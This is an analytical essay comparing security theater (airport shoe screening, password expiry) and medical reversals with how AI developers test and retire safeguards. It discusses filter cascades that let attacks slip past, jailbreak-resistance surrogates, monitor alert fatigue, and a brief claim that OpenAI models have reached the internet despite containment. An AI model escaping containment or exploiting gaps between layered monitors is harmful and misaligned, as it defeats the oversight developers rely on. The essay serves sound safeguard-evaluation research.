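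The department then made the problem harder to fix. It classified a key finding as top secret and limited access to it to thirteen people, none of them TSA leaders, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Noem testified that her department had carried out all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this. The department disputes his conclusions about the policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*.

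Duckworth demanded in April 2026 that TSA restore the shoes-off rule. In November, Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing that the change had never put anyone at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*). The shoes-on policy remains in force.

Because the audit is classified, outsiders cannot judge how serious the gap is. Although the rule was unpopular and the checkpoints often failed, it may well have been the only reason shoes were X-rayed at some of them. That counts against the common view that shoe removal was pure theater. The case also complicates the theory of blame. Duckworth blamed Noem by name before anyone had come to harm, as the theory predicts. But once officials had ended the rule, they defended that decision as firmly as their predecessors had defended the rule.

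### Passwords that expire

Many organisations used to make staff change their passwords every 90 days or so. The idea goes back at least to guidance from the US Department of Defense in 1985, which gave a formula for the chance that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime:

P = L × R / S

Here L is how long the password lasts, R is the number of guesses the attacker can make in a given time, and S is the number of possible passwords. Six random letters give about 309 million possibilities. An attacker who makes 10,000 guesses a day has a 1.2% chance of finding such a password if it lasts 360 days, and a 0.3% chance if it lasts 90.

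This fourfold improvement applies to each password, not to the account. Over the same 360 days, the attacker can try to guess four passwords, each with a 0.3% chance of success, so the total chance is still about 1.2%. Changing passwords frequently therefore does almost nothing to stop someone who keeps guessing. Its main benefit is to lock out an attacker who already has the old password, and this works only if the attacker can't guess the new one from it.

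In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter of the University of North Carolina tested that condition. The university had required its students and staff to change their passwords every three months. The researchers obtained the encrypted passwords of former students and staff, cracked many of them, and studied how people changed one password into the next in about 7,700 accounts. People tended to make small, predictable changes, such as raising a number by one or replacing an "s" with a dollar sign. For 17% of the accounts, an attacker who knew the old password would need about five guesses to find the new one. An attacker who had also stolen the encrypted password file could find 41% of new passwords within seconds.

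The researchers could study only passwords they had cracked, which were probably weaker than average. Even so, their result is more direct evidence against the rule than the covert airport tests are against shoe removal, because they tested whether forced changes achieved their purpose. The rule still locked out some intruders, but it also annoyed users and encouraged them to choose passwords that were easy to alter.

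In June 2017, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for US federal agencies, reversed its advice and wrote that organisations "should not" require users to change their passwords periodically. In NIST's vocabulary, "should not" discourages a practice without forbidding it. The 2025 revision changed the wording to "shall not", which forbids it. Both versions still require a change if there is evidence that somebody has compromised the password.

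NIST's advice came seven years after the North Carolina study, and the ban came fifteen years after it. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford had already criticised password expiry in 2006 as a leftover from the age of mainframes. The rule outlasted NIST's change in some places because other bodies had written it into their own standards, and each had to remove it separately. The payment card industry's 2022 standard still listed 90-day changes as one of two options for accounts protected only by a password.

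### What accumulation costs

The most obvious problem with accumulated safety measures is that they take up attention. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes a study of crews who did routine, repetitive work at Logan Water, an Australian utility. The researchers found that the crews' safety depended mostly on the teams' own habits and had little to do with safety documents. The paperwork also took supervisors away from their other duties. This was one organisation with experienced crews, and documents may matter more where the work is new or changes often, as it does in AI.

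False alarms add up too. If a developer runs ten filters and each independently blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block almost 5%. False alarms that a person must check are a bigger burden. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, twenty detectors that each raised one false alert a day could take up to ten hours a day to check, and tired staff might start to dismiss alerts without looking properly.

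Another danger is false confidence. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted. A review that approves every model, safe or dangerous, is one example. Each such activity makes a list of measures look more thorough, and readers who count measures without asking what each could detect will trust the longest list most.

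People who must follow a rule they think is pointless often obey its wording and ignore its purpose, as the North Carolina students did when they added one to a number. Karnofsky argues that safety policies can have the same effect inside an AI company, where staff who must implement a safeguard they find unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording while doing little about the risk.

Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause on its own. Karnofsky says he therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards would be ready in time. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He also worries that the focus on preventing theft of model weights drew effort away from many small improvements that would have improved the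 company's overall security.

This account comes from one insider, who had pushed for the rewrite for about a year and was defending it. It is also mainly about commitments that were too demanding, which is a different problem from having too many. Still, he had little reason to invent the pressure, since admitting to it casts some doubt on the company's earlier risk assessments.

### When a long list is defense in depth

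Security engineers use several imperfect measures together so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others, an approach called defense in depth. If three filters each miss 20% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. Removing one filter because the others usually catch the same attacks would raise that figure to 4%.

Extra filters help only to the extent that they catch attacks the others miss. If three filters each stop 80% of attacks but all miss the same 20%, the second and third add expense without stopping anything more. The way the layers are connected also matters. Suppose a probe and a classifier each catch 90% of attacks, independently of each other. If both check every request and either can block it, together they catch 99%. If the classifier sees only what the probe flags, as in the cheaper designs that Anthropic and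 Google DeepMind now use, they catch 81%, which is less than the classifier would catch alone. That arrangement may be worthwhile because it saves money, but it doesn't add a second line of defense.

Imperfect layers also work better against some threats than others. Schneier argued that COVID-19 precautions with obvious flaws would still help greatly. But unlike a virus, terrorists and people who write jailbreaks look for flaws, so a layer with a well-known gap may stop only the careless ones.

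A long list of safety measures is defense in depth if each measure can stop some attacks that the others miss, and if somebody regularly tests whether it still does. If the measures share a weakness, or nobody can name an attack that a particular measure would stop, then a list whose length comforts people is security theater. Noem's appeal to several layers of screening does not meet the standard for defense in depth at any checkpoint where none of the remaining layers can examine a shoe.

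Sometimes nobody knows whether a safety layer adds anything, and finding out takes careful measurement. The sensible choice then depends on the resources the layer uses and the harm that removing it could cause. A developer has good reason to keep a filter of uncertain value against biological weapons if it takes few resources to run, because the harm it might prevent is enormous and irreversible. The case is much weaker for keeping a quarterly test that occupies the staff who would otherwise be building a better one.

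## How does medicine find out that a standard treatment fails?

Medical researchers have spent decades testing treatments that doctors already use, and a good many of those treatments have failed. A medical reversal occurs when a better study finds that an established practice is no better than what it replaced or than doing less. A treatment can also be replaced because something better comes along. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, a review of how doctors stop using treatments, gives the example of tenecteplase, a heart attack drug that proved superior to an older one, alteplase. Patients who had received alteplase had still benefited from it. After a reversal, however, doctors learn that their patients ran the risks of a treatment without benefiting. Similarly, an AI developer that swaps a filter for a stronger one has not shown that the old filter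 was useless.

A treatment can also stop being worthwhile because circumstances change. For decades, doctors recommended aspirin to prevent heart attacks in people who had never had one. Then smoking became less common and the general risk of heart disease fell, so aspirin had fewer heart attacks to prevent but still caused bleeding. Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, in *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, use aspirin as an example of evidence shifting for reasons unrelated to the drug. For these people aspirin became obsolete, whereas a reversed treatment was ineffective all along. Kacew, Haslam and colleagues (2024) stress this difference in *Cross-sectional evaluation of medical reversals among National Institute of Health guideline practices*, but a single trial can't always establish it, because a treatment that shows no benefit today may have had one thirty years ago.

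### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors were optimistic that drugs for irregular heartbeats could prevent these deaths, according to *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators*. Researchers had tested whether suppressing the extra beats helped, but Wiki Journal Club notes that their studies were too small to be conclusive.

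The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US government funded, began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987. The researchers first gave patients the drugs openly to see who responded, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Only patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed entered the main comparison, so the drugs worked in all of them by the measure doctors relied on. The researchers then randomly assigned each of these patients to an active drug (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

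In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many of the patients taking them were dying. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* reproduces the final figures, which cover an average of ten months per patient.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
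| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs more than doubled deaths from the cause they were supposed to prevent. The researchers kept testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial early too. Too many patients had died in their first two weeks on the drug, and there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

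Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practices. A doctor with 50 such patients would have expected about four deaths in ten months with the drugs and two without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were few other warning signs, since fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups. The doctor's recordings would also have shown the extra beats disappearing, as intended.

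### Why the heartbeat was the wrong measure

The extra beats were a surrogate outcome, a stand-in for the outcome that matters. Researchers use surrogates because they are quicker and easier to measure. Here the reasoning was that extra beats predict death and the drugs remove extra beats, so the drugs should prevent deaths.

This reasoning can fail in two ways. The extra beats may only be a sign of heart damage, which would remain just as dangerous without them. The drug may also do harm by some other route that a recording of the extra beats would not show. At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the 755 patients on the drugs would have died, but 63 did. If suppressing the extra beats saved ten people, the drugs must have killed about 47 others in some other way. The trial's investigators wrote in 1991 that they did not know how the drugs caused these deaths.

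The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should not give encainide or flecainide to patients like those in the trial, even though the drugs may suppress extra heartbeats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that some doctors wrongly applied this result to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom the trial had no data. Similarly, a filter that fails on one AI model may still work on another, so developers should be careful about applying a bad result to other models.

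### How often tested treatments fail

Vinay Prasad and colleagues, in *A decade of reversal* (2013), reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice that doctors already used. The practice failed in 146 cases (40%) and held up in 138 (38%). The other 79 articles were inconclusive.

Six years later, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) published a larger count in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They went through 7,036 articles in *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices and set aside 1,373 that tested new ones. Of the remaining 1,644, they identified 415 in which an established practice had failed. They then searched for systematic reviews,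 which combine the evidence from many studies, and dropped 19 cases that a review contradicted, leaving 396 reversals.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues give this as 13% of all randomised trials, but that total includes trials of new treatments, which could not have been reversals. The share among trials of established practices is 24%. The choice of journal may explain part of the gap between 24% and Prasad's 40%. In the 2019 count, reversals made up 8.6% of the *New England Journal*'s articles and only 4.3% of the *Lancet*'s.

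Several of the 396 practices were precautions or forms of monitoring, so they resemble AI safeguards fairly closely. In one trial, ten intensive care units required staff to wear gloves and gowns for every contact with a patient, while ten others carried on as usual. Patients picked up antibiotic-resistant bacteria at similar rates in both groups. Another trial examined a catheter that doctors thread into the artery leading to the lungs to monitor patients with heart failure. The catheter raised the share of patients who had complications from 11.5% to 21.9% and made no difference to how many survived. Monitoring only helps patients if doctors can do something useful with what they learn. OpenAI had the same difficulty in June 2026, when a security alert worked but staff let the evaluation continue.

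Researchers have since made narrower counts. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers leading cancer journals, and Kacew and colleagues examined what American health officials recommended during the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Count | What it covers | Established practices tested | Failed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *A decade of reversal* | One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
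| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |
| Kacew and colleagues | US recommendations on COVID-19 | 72 | 25 | 35% |

### Why 40% of medicine has not failed

These percentages don't measure the share of all medical practices that fail. Steven Novella, a neurologist at Yale, points out on the website Science-Based Medicine that researchers who test an established practice usually have some reason to doubt it, and that leading journals may prefer to publish reversals.

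Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 are useless. Researchers suspect 80 of the useless ones and 120 of the others, and test all 200. They would find that 40% of the tested practices are useless, although only 10% of all practices are. If researchers were worse at guessing which practices are useless, the two figures would be closer together.

American officials recommended 224 new practices for COVID-19. By late 2023, researchers had tested only 72 of them in randomised trials, and 25 of those had failed. The failure rate across all 224 could therefore be anywhere from 11%, if every untested practice worked, to 79%, if none did. Outside the pandemic, many recommendations also lack strong evidence. A review of 76 heart disease guidelines from 2013 to 2024, *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines*,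 found that only 14% of the recommendations rested on the strongest grade of evidence, while 46% rested on the weakest, which includes expert opinion.

Practices that start out with good evidence seem to be overturned much less often. Ruchon and colleagues followed up 408 trials from the early 2000s that an information service for family doctors had selected for quality and relevance. By 2019, later research had contradicted only 35 of them, or 9%, and in about half of these cases a treatment that had seemed not to help turned out to work. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the researchers counted a trial as not reversed even if nobody had studied the question again. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of medical research at Stanford, told Ipaktchian (2012) that many failed practices had entered medicine long ago on thin evidence or none. Most AI safeguards also enter use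 with little or no evidence behind them.

### What counts as a failure

The greatest weakness of these counts is that a failure to prove a benefit can be counted as proof that there is none. Herrera-Perez and colleagues generally classed a trial as negative if it missed its main goal. One of their reversals is breast cancer screening for women in their forties, based on a British trial of about 161,000 women. Deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in the screened group, but the margin of error ran from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. The difference could therefore be due to chance, but it is also compatible with a useful benefit. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, recommended it from the age of 40.

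Small trials make the problem worse. Another of the 396 reversals concerns zopiclone, a sleeping pill, and comes from a trial in which 16 people took the pill and 12 took a placebo. With groups that small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the pill. A later review supported the trial's other finding, that a psychological therapy improved sleep more than the pill. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of all 396 reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

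The count also depends on how the researchers define an established practice. Herrera-Perez and colleagues included practices that doctors used only occasionally, because even those are hard to stop once doctors have adopted them. Some of the 396 practices may therefore never have been standard treatments.

Experts may also disagree about individual verdicts. Kacew and colleagues counted plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients as a reversal, based on a pooled analysis of several trials. Paneth, Joyner and Casadevall replied in *There was no reversal on convalescent plasma* that a larger analysis of 39 trials had found 13% fewer deaths, and that some trials had used too little antibody or treated patients too late. This is a serious objection to the verdict on plasma, but removing plasma from the failures would only lower the count from 25 to 24 of the 72 tested practices.

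A developer that tests a safeguard could make the same mistakes. If five red-teamers do about equally well with and without a filter, the filter may be useless, or five people may be too few to show its effect.

### What AI developers would need

The arrhythmia trial could show that the drugs failed because it had a control group and measured deaths rather than irregular heartbeats. Enough patients died that chance was unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, and the government, which paid for the trial, had no drug to sell. AI developers can meet some of these conditions for some of their safeguards.

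Developers can use a control group when red-teamers test a filter, but this is harder in live use. A developer could randomly assign users to two filters and compare how many harmless requests each one blocks, but an attacker with several accounts would soon find the weaker filter and use it. Commitments are even harder to test. Medical researchers can randomise whole intensive care units, as the glove trial did, but nobody is going to randomise which AI companies adopt a pause commitment.

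These frameworks aim above all to prevent catastrophes, and developers cannot wait for one to learn whether a safeguard works. They measure surrogates instead, such as how long red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. Nobody has shown that better results on these surrogates lead to fewer catastrophes. A filter might take testers weeks to break while real attackers switch to a model without one. The filter might also lead staff to neglect other protections, which could cause harm that the test does not measure, as the heart drugs did. A study of whether novices with access to a model get further in laboratory work is closer to the real outcome, and so more informative, than a count of refused questions. For containment, developers can observe actual failures, since OpenAI's models have reached the internet more than once.

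A standard formula shows how much the number of events matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, at the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial needs roughly this many participants in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group in which the event happens. For the death rates in the arrhythmia trial, the formula gives about 370 patients per group, and the trial had twice that many. If 20% of attacks get past one filter and 10% get past another, about 200 attacks on each filter are enough, provided the attackers don't all copy the same method.

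Now suppose a safeguard halves each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The trial would need about 47,000 company-years in each group. With a dozen developers, it would take almost 8,000 years.

Independent funding is also scarce in AI. Of the 396 medical reversals, 64% came from trials with no industry money and 9% from trials funded only by industry, although industry funded at least a third of all registered trials in a similar period. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because companies mostly fund trials of new products, which cannot produce reversals. Still, a drug company has little reason to look for evidence against a treatment it already sells. Ioannidis wants industry to have a smaller role in funding clinical research.

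AI developers pay for most tests of their own safeguards and can agree on limits to what outsiders assess, as OpenAI did with Redwood Research. But their interests are more mixed than a drug company's. Developers want their safeguards to look strong to regulators and the public, yet they also pay to run them and lose customers when the safeguards block harmless requests. They may therefore be too quick to believe that an expensive safeguard does nothing, so independent testing is as important when they want to drop a safeguard as when they want to advertise one.

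Finally, unlike most diseases, attackers adapt. Hearts respond to flecainide as they did in 1989, so the arrhythmia trial is still good evidence about patients like those it enrolled. When a filter passes a test, that result goes out of date much sooner. Failures are more lasting evidence, since a filter that attackers can easily break today will probably not stop better-equipped ones next year. Medicine's closest equivalent to an adapting attacker is bacteria, which evolve resistance to antibiotics. Hospitals therefore keep testing samples from patients to see which drugs still work, however well those drugs did in their original trials.

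## Why do failed treatments stay in use?

A trial can show that a treatment fails, but patients gain nothing until doctors stop giving it. The review *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* calls this step de-adoption and defines it as discontinuing a practice after adopting it. The review found 43 terms for it across 109 publications. The most common, "disinvest", appeared in 39% of the publications, while "de-adopt" appeared in only 3%. Anyone who searches for just one term will miss much of the research.

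The reviewers divided de-adoption into four phases: identifying the failing practice, reducing its use, measuring whether use falls, and preventing a return to it. Only two of the 109 publications discussed the last phase. The reviewers thought that without a plan for it, doctors would very probably return to the old practice, knowingly or not.

The review also combined 13 earlier frameworks into a model of how to end a practice. Under this model, people first choose a target, giving priority to practices that do harm, that strong evidence counts against, or that have a good alternative. They involve doctors and others affected from the start. Next they identify what keeps the practice in use, which may be historical, political or financial, and choose a method that addresses those obstacles. Then they measure use, costs and any harm. *De-adoption and its 43 related terms*, a commentary on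 the review, doubts that any single model can drive this work, because local circumstances differ so much.

### Tight blood-sugar control

Critically ill people often have high blood sugar, even if they don't have diabetes, and those with high blood sugar are more likely to die. In 2001 researchers in Leuven, Belgium, reported that surgical patients in intensive care were less likely to die if staff used insulin to keep their blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre. Critical care organisations pushed for early adoption in both surgical and medical units, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In 2006 the Leuven researchers reported that they could not reproduce the result in their own medical unit.

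The failed replication did little to slow the practice. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, an American programme to improve surgical care made tight control a quality measure, used to judge hospitals. Two American medical associations recommended tight control for critically ill patients in 2007 and 2008, citing the highest grade of evidence. Hospitals also began to apply the measure to patients who had not had surgery.

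A much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, then found that tight control increased deaths. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009) reports results for 6,104 adults randomly assigned to a target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or a target of 180 or less. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of the others, or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Severe low blood sugar, which is itself dangerous, affected 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% of the rest.

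*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examined how American hospitals responded to the two trials, using the records of 353,464 patients in 113 intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. It counted a patient as under tight control if their most extreme blood sugar reading on the first day was between 80 and 110. The final column below comes from Bejaimal's summary of the study, *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence-based literature*.

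| First-day reading | Before the Leuven trial | Change per quarter after Leuven | Change after NICE-SUGAR | End of 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tight control (80–110 mg/dL) | 17.2% | Up 1.7% | None | 27.5% |
| Low (below 70) | 3.0% | Up 2.5% | Immediate fall of 22.4%, then none | 5.2% |
| High (180 or above) | 40.2% | Down 0.6% | None | 33.0% |

The changes are relative, so a rise of 1.7% takes 17.2% to about 17.5%, not to 18.9%. Quarterly rises of that size bring the share to about 28% over the 29 quarters between the two trials. The title of ACP's *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015) is accurate, but adoption was slow too. If hospitals had abandoned tight control at the same slow pace, the share would have fallen to about 22% by the end of 2012, but it hardly changed.

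The study probably understates how much hospitals changed. It recorded blood sugar rather than insulin, and some patients have normal readings without treatment, so even if hospitals had stopped the treatment completely, the share in the tight range might have fallen back only to around 17%. The immediate fall in low readings also suggests that some staff became more careful with insulin as soon as they heard about the deaths. Still, patients' readings were as likely to be in the tight range almost four years after the trial as before it.

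Hospitals elsewhere behaved differently. In the seven Dutch units covered by *Trends in practice of blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2015), average blood sugar rose after NICE-SUGAR and low readings became rarer. The paper reports that changes were more frequent after a unit had rewritten its own guideline than after the trial or a revised international guideline. Some changes had no apparent connection with local guidelines, so rewriting one wasn't always necessary. But a local guideline, unlike a medical journal article, contains instructions that a nurse can follow for the patient in front of her.

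Australia and New Zealand had almost no intensive insulin treatment to abandon when its supposed benefit turned out not to exist. None of the 49 units in *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* had used it, either before or after NICE-SUGAR. A doctor writing in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* had long complained that American hospitals took 5 to 15 years to adopt well-supported practices, but came to see one advantage in the delay, which gave the research time to mature. ACP reports that a commentary published alongside the American study likewise advised hospitals to introduce new practices gradually and wait for several well-conducted studies where they can.

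AI developers can't always wait that long, since a new model may need a safeguard before anyone has tested it thoroughly, but they can avoid making that safeguard hard to remove. Tight control became harder to question once hospitals were judged on it as a measure of quality. An AI safeguard could become entrenched in the same way if an industry standard or a customer's contract required it by name.

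### A treatment that patients dropped quickly

Many women take hormones to relieve the symptoms of menopause. By the 1990s doctors also prescribed them widely, believing they protected women's health in later life. American pharmacies filled 58 million prescriptions in 1995 and 90 million in 1999, according to *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004). In July 2002 a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, reported that a combination of oestrogen and progestin caused heart disease and other harm. Within a year, prescriptions for Prempro, the main brand of that combination, fell by 66%.

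A 1998 trial had already found problems with hormone therapy, but among women having mammograms in San Francisco, use fell by only about 1% per quarter afterward, compared with 18% per quarter after the 2002 trial. The later trial received far more publicity. It also enrolled healthy women, and most users were healthy, so it was harder for a woman or her doctor to assume that the result did not apply to her.

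Drug companies also cut their promotion of hormone therapy. *Promotion and prescribing of hormone therapy after report of harm* (2004) found that spending fell by 37% within nine months, while prescriptions fell by 32%. Companies may have stopped promoting a product they could no longer sell, so it is hard to say how much the cuts reduced prescriptions. When they later began to promote a lower-dose version of Prempro, prescriptions for it rose modestly.

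A woman who read about the trial in a newspaper could stop taking her pills that day. Patients in intensive care are often unconscious and rarely know what blood sugar target their nurses are working to. Hospitals also could not stop using insulin, which many patients need, so they had to agree on a new target and get every shift to follow it. These differences probably explain much of the contrast, although nobody has tested them against each other.

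Rapid abandonment also went too far. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains oestrogen alone, fell by a third, although the 2002 report was about oestrogen combined with progestin. Research summarised in the Australasian Menopause Society's *Misinterpretation of WHI results decreased use of hormones* found large declines in use among younger women and those with more hot flushes and night sweats, for whom guidelines often recommend the treatment. Some of these women may have gone without relief because of risks that researchers had documented in older women.

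The official warnings on hormone-based menopause drugs lasted much longer than the alarm over the trial. A warning is itself a safety measure, and regulators took more than two decades to reconsider this one, although patients had reacted to the trial within months. The FDA, the American drug regulator, asked manufacturers to remove statements about heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the most prominent warning on the label (FDA, 2025). It has since approved new labels for a first batch of six products. Perrone (2025) reports in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that some doctors supported the change and others worried that the process behind it was flawed.

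### Choosing Wisely

In 2012 nine American medical societies published lists of 45 tests and treatments that doctors commonly used without strong evidence. The lists were part of Choosing Wisely, a campaign the ABIM Foundation ran to get doctors and patients to talk about whether a test or treatment was necessary. More than 80 societies eventually joined, and together they made over 700 recommendations, according to the foundation's *Choosing Wisely*. The campaign inspired similar ones in more than two dozen other countries.

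*Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* (Mafi, Reid and colleagues, 2021) examined claims for more than 21 million older Americans covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme. It tracked 32 services that offer no net benefit in particular circumstances, such as antibiotics for an uncomplicated cold. The share of patients who received at least one of them fell only slightly, from 36.3% in 2014 to 33.6% in 2018.

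That average combines decreases and increases. Unnecessary testing before surgery fell by 22% and unnecessary screening by 23%. But opioid use for acute back pain rose from 154 to 182 uses per 1,000 patients, and unnecessary antibiotic use for respiratory and ear infections rose from 75 to 82. A patient who is in pain or expects a prescription may press a doctor for treatment, whereas few patients ask for more blood tests before a minor operation. Mafi and colleagues had no comparison group that the campaign had not reached, so they could not tell how much it contributed to either change.

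Evaluations of individual projects point to the same weakness. Across 131 articles published up to mid-2019, recommendations had the intended effect in 13% of cases when they were only published, and in 65% when a health system actively tried to change what doctors did. Projects succeeded 77% of the time when they combined several methods and 47% when they used only one. The true success rates are probably lower, because only 17% of the studies had a control group and hospitals may not write up failed projects.

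The campaign ended in 2023. The foundation no longer maintains the lists, and the American Academy of Family Physicians has stopped updating its own recommendations (AAFP, *American Family Physician and Choosing Wisely*). The practices the campaign opposed are still in use. Medicare was still spending $3.6 billion a year on 47 low-value services between 2018 and 2020 (Iversen, 2025, *Reducing low-value care in Medicare could yield $4 billion in annual savings*).

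### What gets doctors to stop

Niven (2015), in *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine*, says that the most common way to end a practice is to wait for published research to spread, and that this is also the least successful way. A review he led found 26 studies of practices that nobody had actively tried to end, and use fell in 23 of them. This does not show that waiting works well, because the reviewers counted any reduction, however small or slow, and several of the studies covered the same event, the collapse in hormone prescriptions.

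Use fell in all 13 studies of an active effort to reduce a treatment's use. Nine of the 13 looked at drugs that manufacturers had withdrawn from the market, and seven of those nine looked at the painkiller rofecoxib. Withdrawal works because doctors cannot prescribe a drug that is no longer sold. Weaker steps had failed for some of the same drugs. American doctors kept prescribing the diet drug fenfluramine after reports of harm, and stopped only when it left the market. Another drug, cisapride, was used just as much after the regulator put its most serious warning on the label.

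Withdrawing a treatment can also push people towards a substitute. After rofecoxib was withdrawn, many doctors assumed that similar drugs were dangerous too, and prescribed more of the older painkillers. Whether patients were better off then depended on the older drugs as well as on rofecoxib. An AI developer that switches off a filter should expect a similar shift, since staff may rely more on the remaining protections.

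Health systems have to persuade doctors to stop using most failed practices, because most are not products that a company can withdraw. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 140 randomised trials of ways to persuade them and pooled the results of 69. One common method, audit and feedback, records how often each doctor uses a practice and shows the doctor the result, often beside colleagues' figures. The table gives the main comparisons with doing nothing. An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors used the practice less.

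| Method | Trials | Odds ratio (95% margin of error) | Estimated change in use | Certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Educating doctors | 11 | 0.86 (0.72 to 1.03) | −10% | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | 0.82 (0.67 to 1.00) | −13% | Low |
| Educating doctors, with prompts or other help in making decisions | 4 | 0.77 (0.34 to 1.77) | −16% | Very low |
| Educating doctors, with audit and feedback | 20 | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.84) | −23% | Moderate |
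| Educating doctors and patients | 10 | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.83) | −30% | Low |
| Educating doctors and patients, with audit and feedback | 5 | 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00) | −34% | Low |

If 30% of patients were receiving a useless treatment, the best-supported method would cut that to about 23%. This is a worthwhile gain, but most of those patients would still get the treatment. Over half the trials were about antibiotics, which help some patients, so doctors had to learn when to withhold them. Stopping a practice altogether may be easier. The median trial followed doctors for only 287 days, so it is unclear whether the gains last.

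Hospitals can also change what happens by default. If a hospital takes a blood test off the standard list that doctors approve with one click, patients no longer get the test unless a doctor asks for it. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* found 50 studies of default changes, alerts, templates and messages in family medicine and similar settings. Changing defaults is promising because it doesn't depend on persuasion or memory, but the trials on help with decisions that Raudasoja and colleagues pooled were too few and too varied to show whether it works.

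Many people also recommend changing what insurers pay for, but few have tested it. The de-adoption review predicted that new policies and payment rules would work best, but found no study of a health system that had cut funding for a practice because a trial had overturned it.

Norway has recently tried to go beyond advice. *Reducing unwarranted variation in low-value health care in Norway* describes a national programme that the heads of the regional health authorities launched after several campaigns had made little difference. The campaigns were based on the assumption that doctors would change once they knew the evidence and saw how much practice varied between hospitals. The programme's first targets include certain shoulder operations and stomach examinations in people under 45. They were chosen partly because they were expensive, common and fairly risky.

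### How guidelines age

Guidelines are medicine's closest equivalent to a safety framework, because they set out what practitioners should do and need regular revision. In 2001 Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked 17 guidelines issued by an American health agency and found that seven needed a major update and six a minor one. They estimated that half of all such guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years, and advised checking each one every three years.

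In 2014, Laura Martínez García and colleagues examined individual recommendations from Spanish guidelines and found that about one in five was out of date within three years, or roughly 7% a year. At that rate, a guideline with 20 recommendations has a 77% chance of at least one going out of date within a year, assuming they do so independently. An annual review of an AI framework with dozens of measures should therefore usually find something to change, and a developer that reports every year that all its measures are still adequate may not be looking closely.

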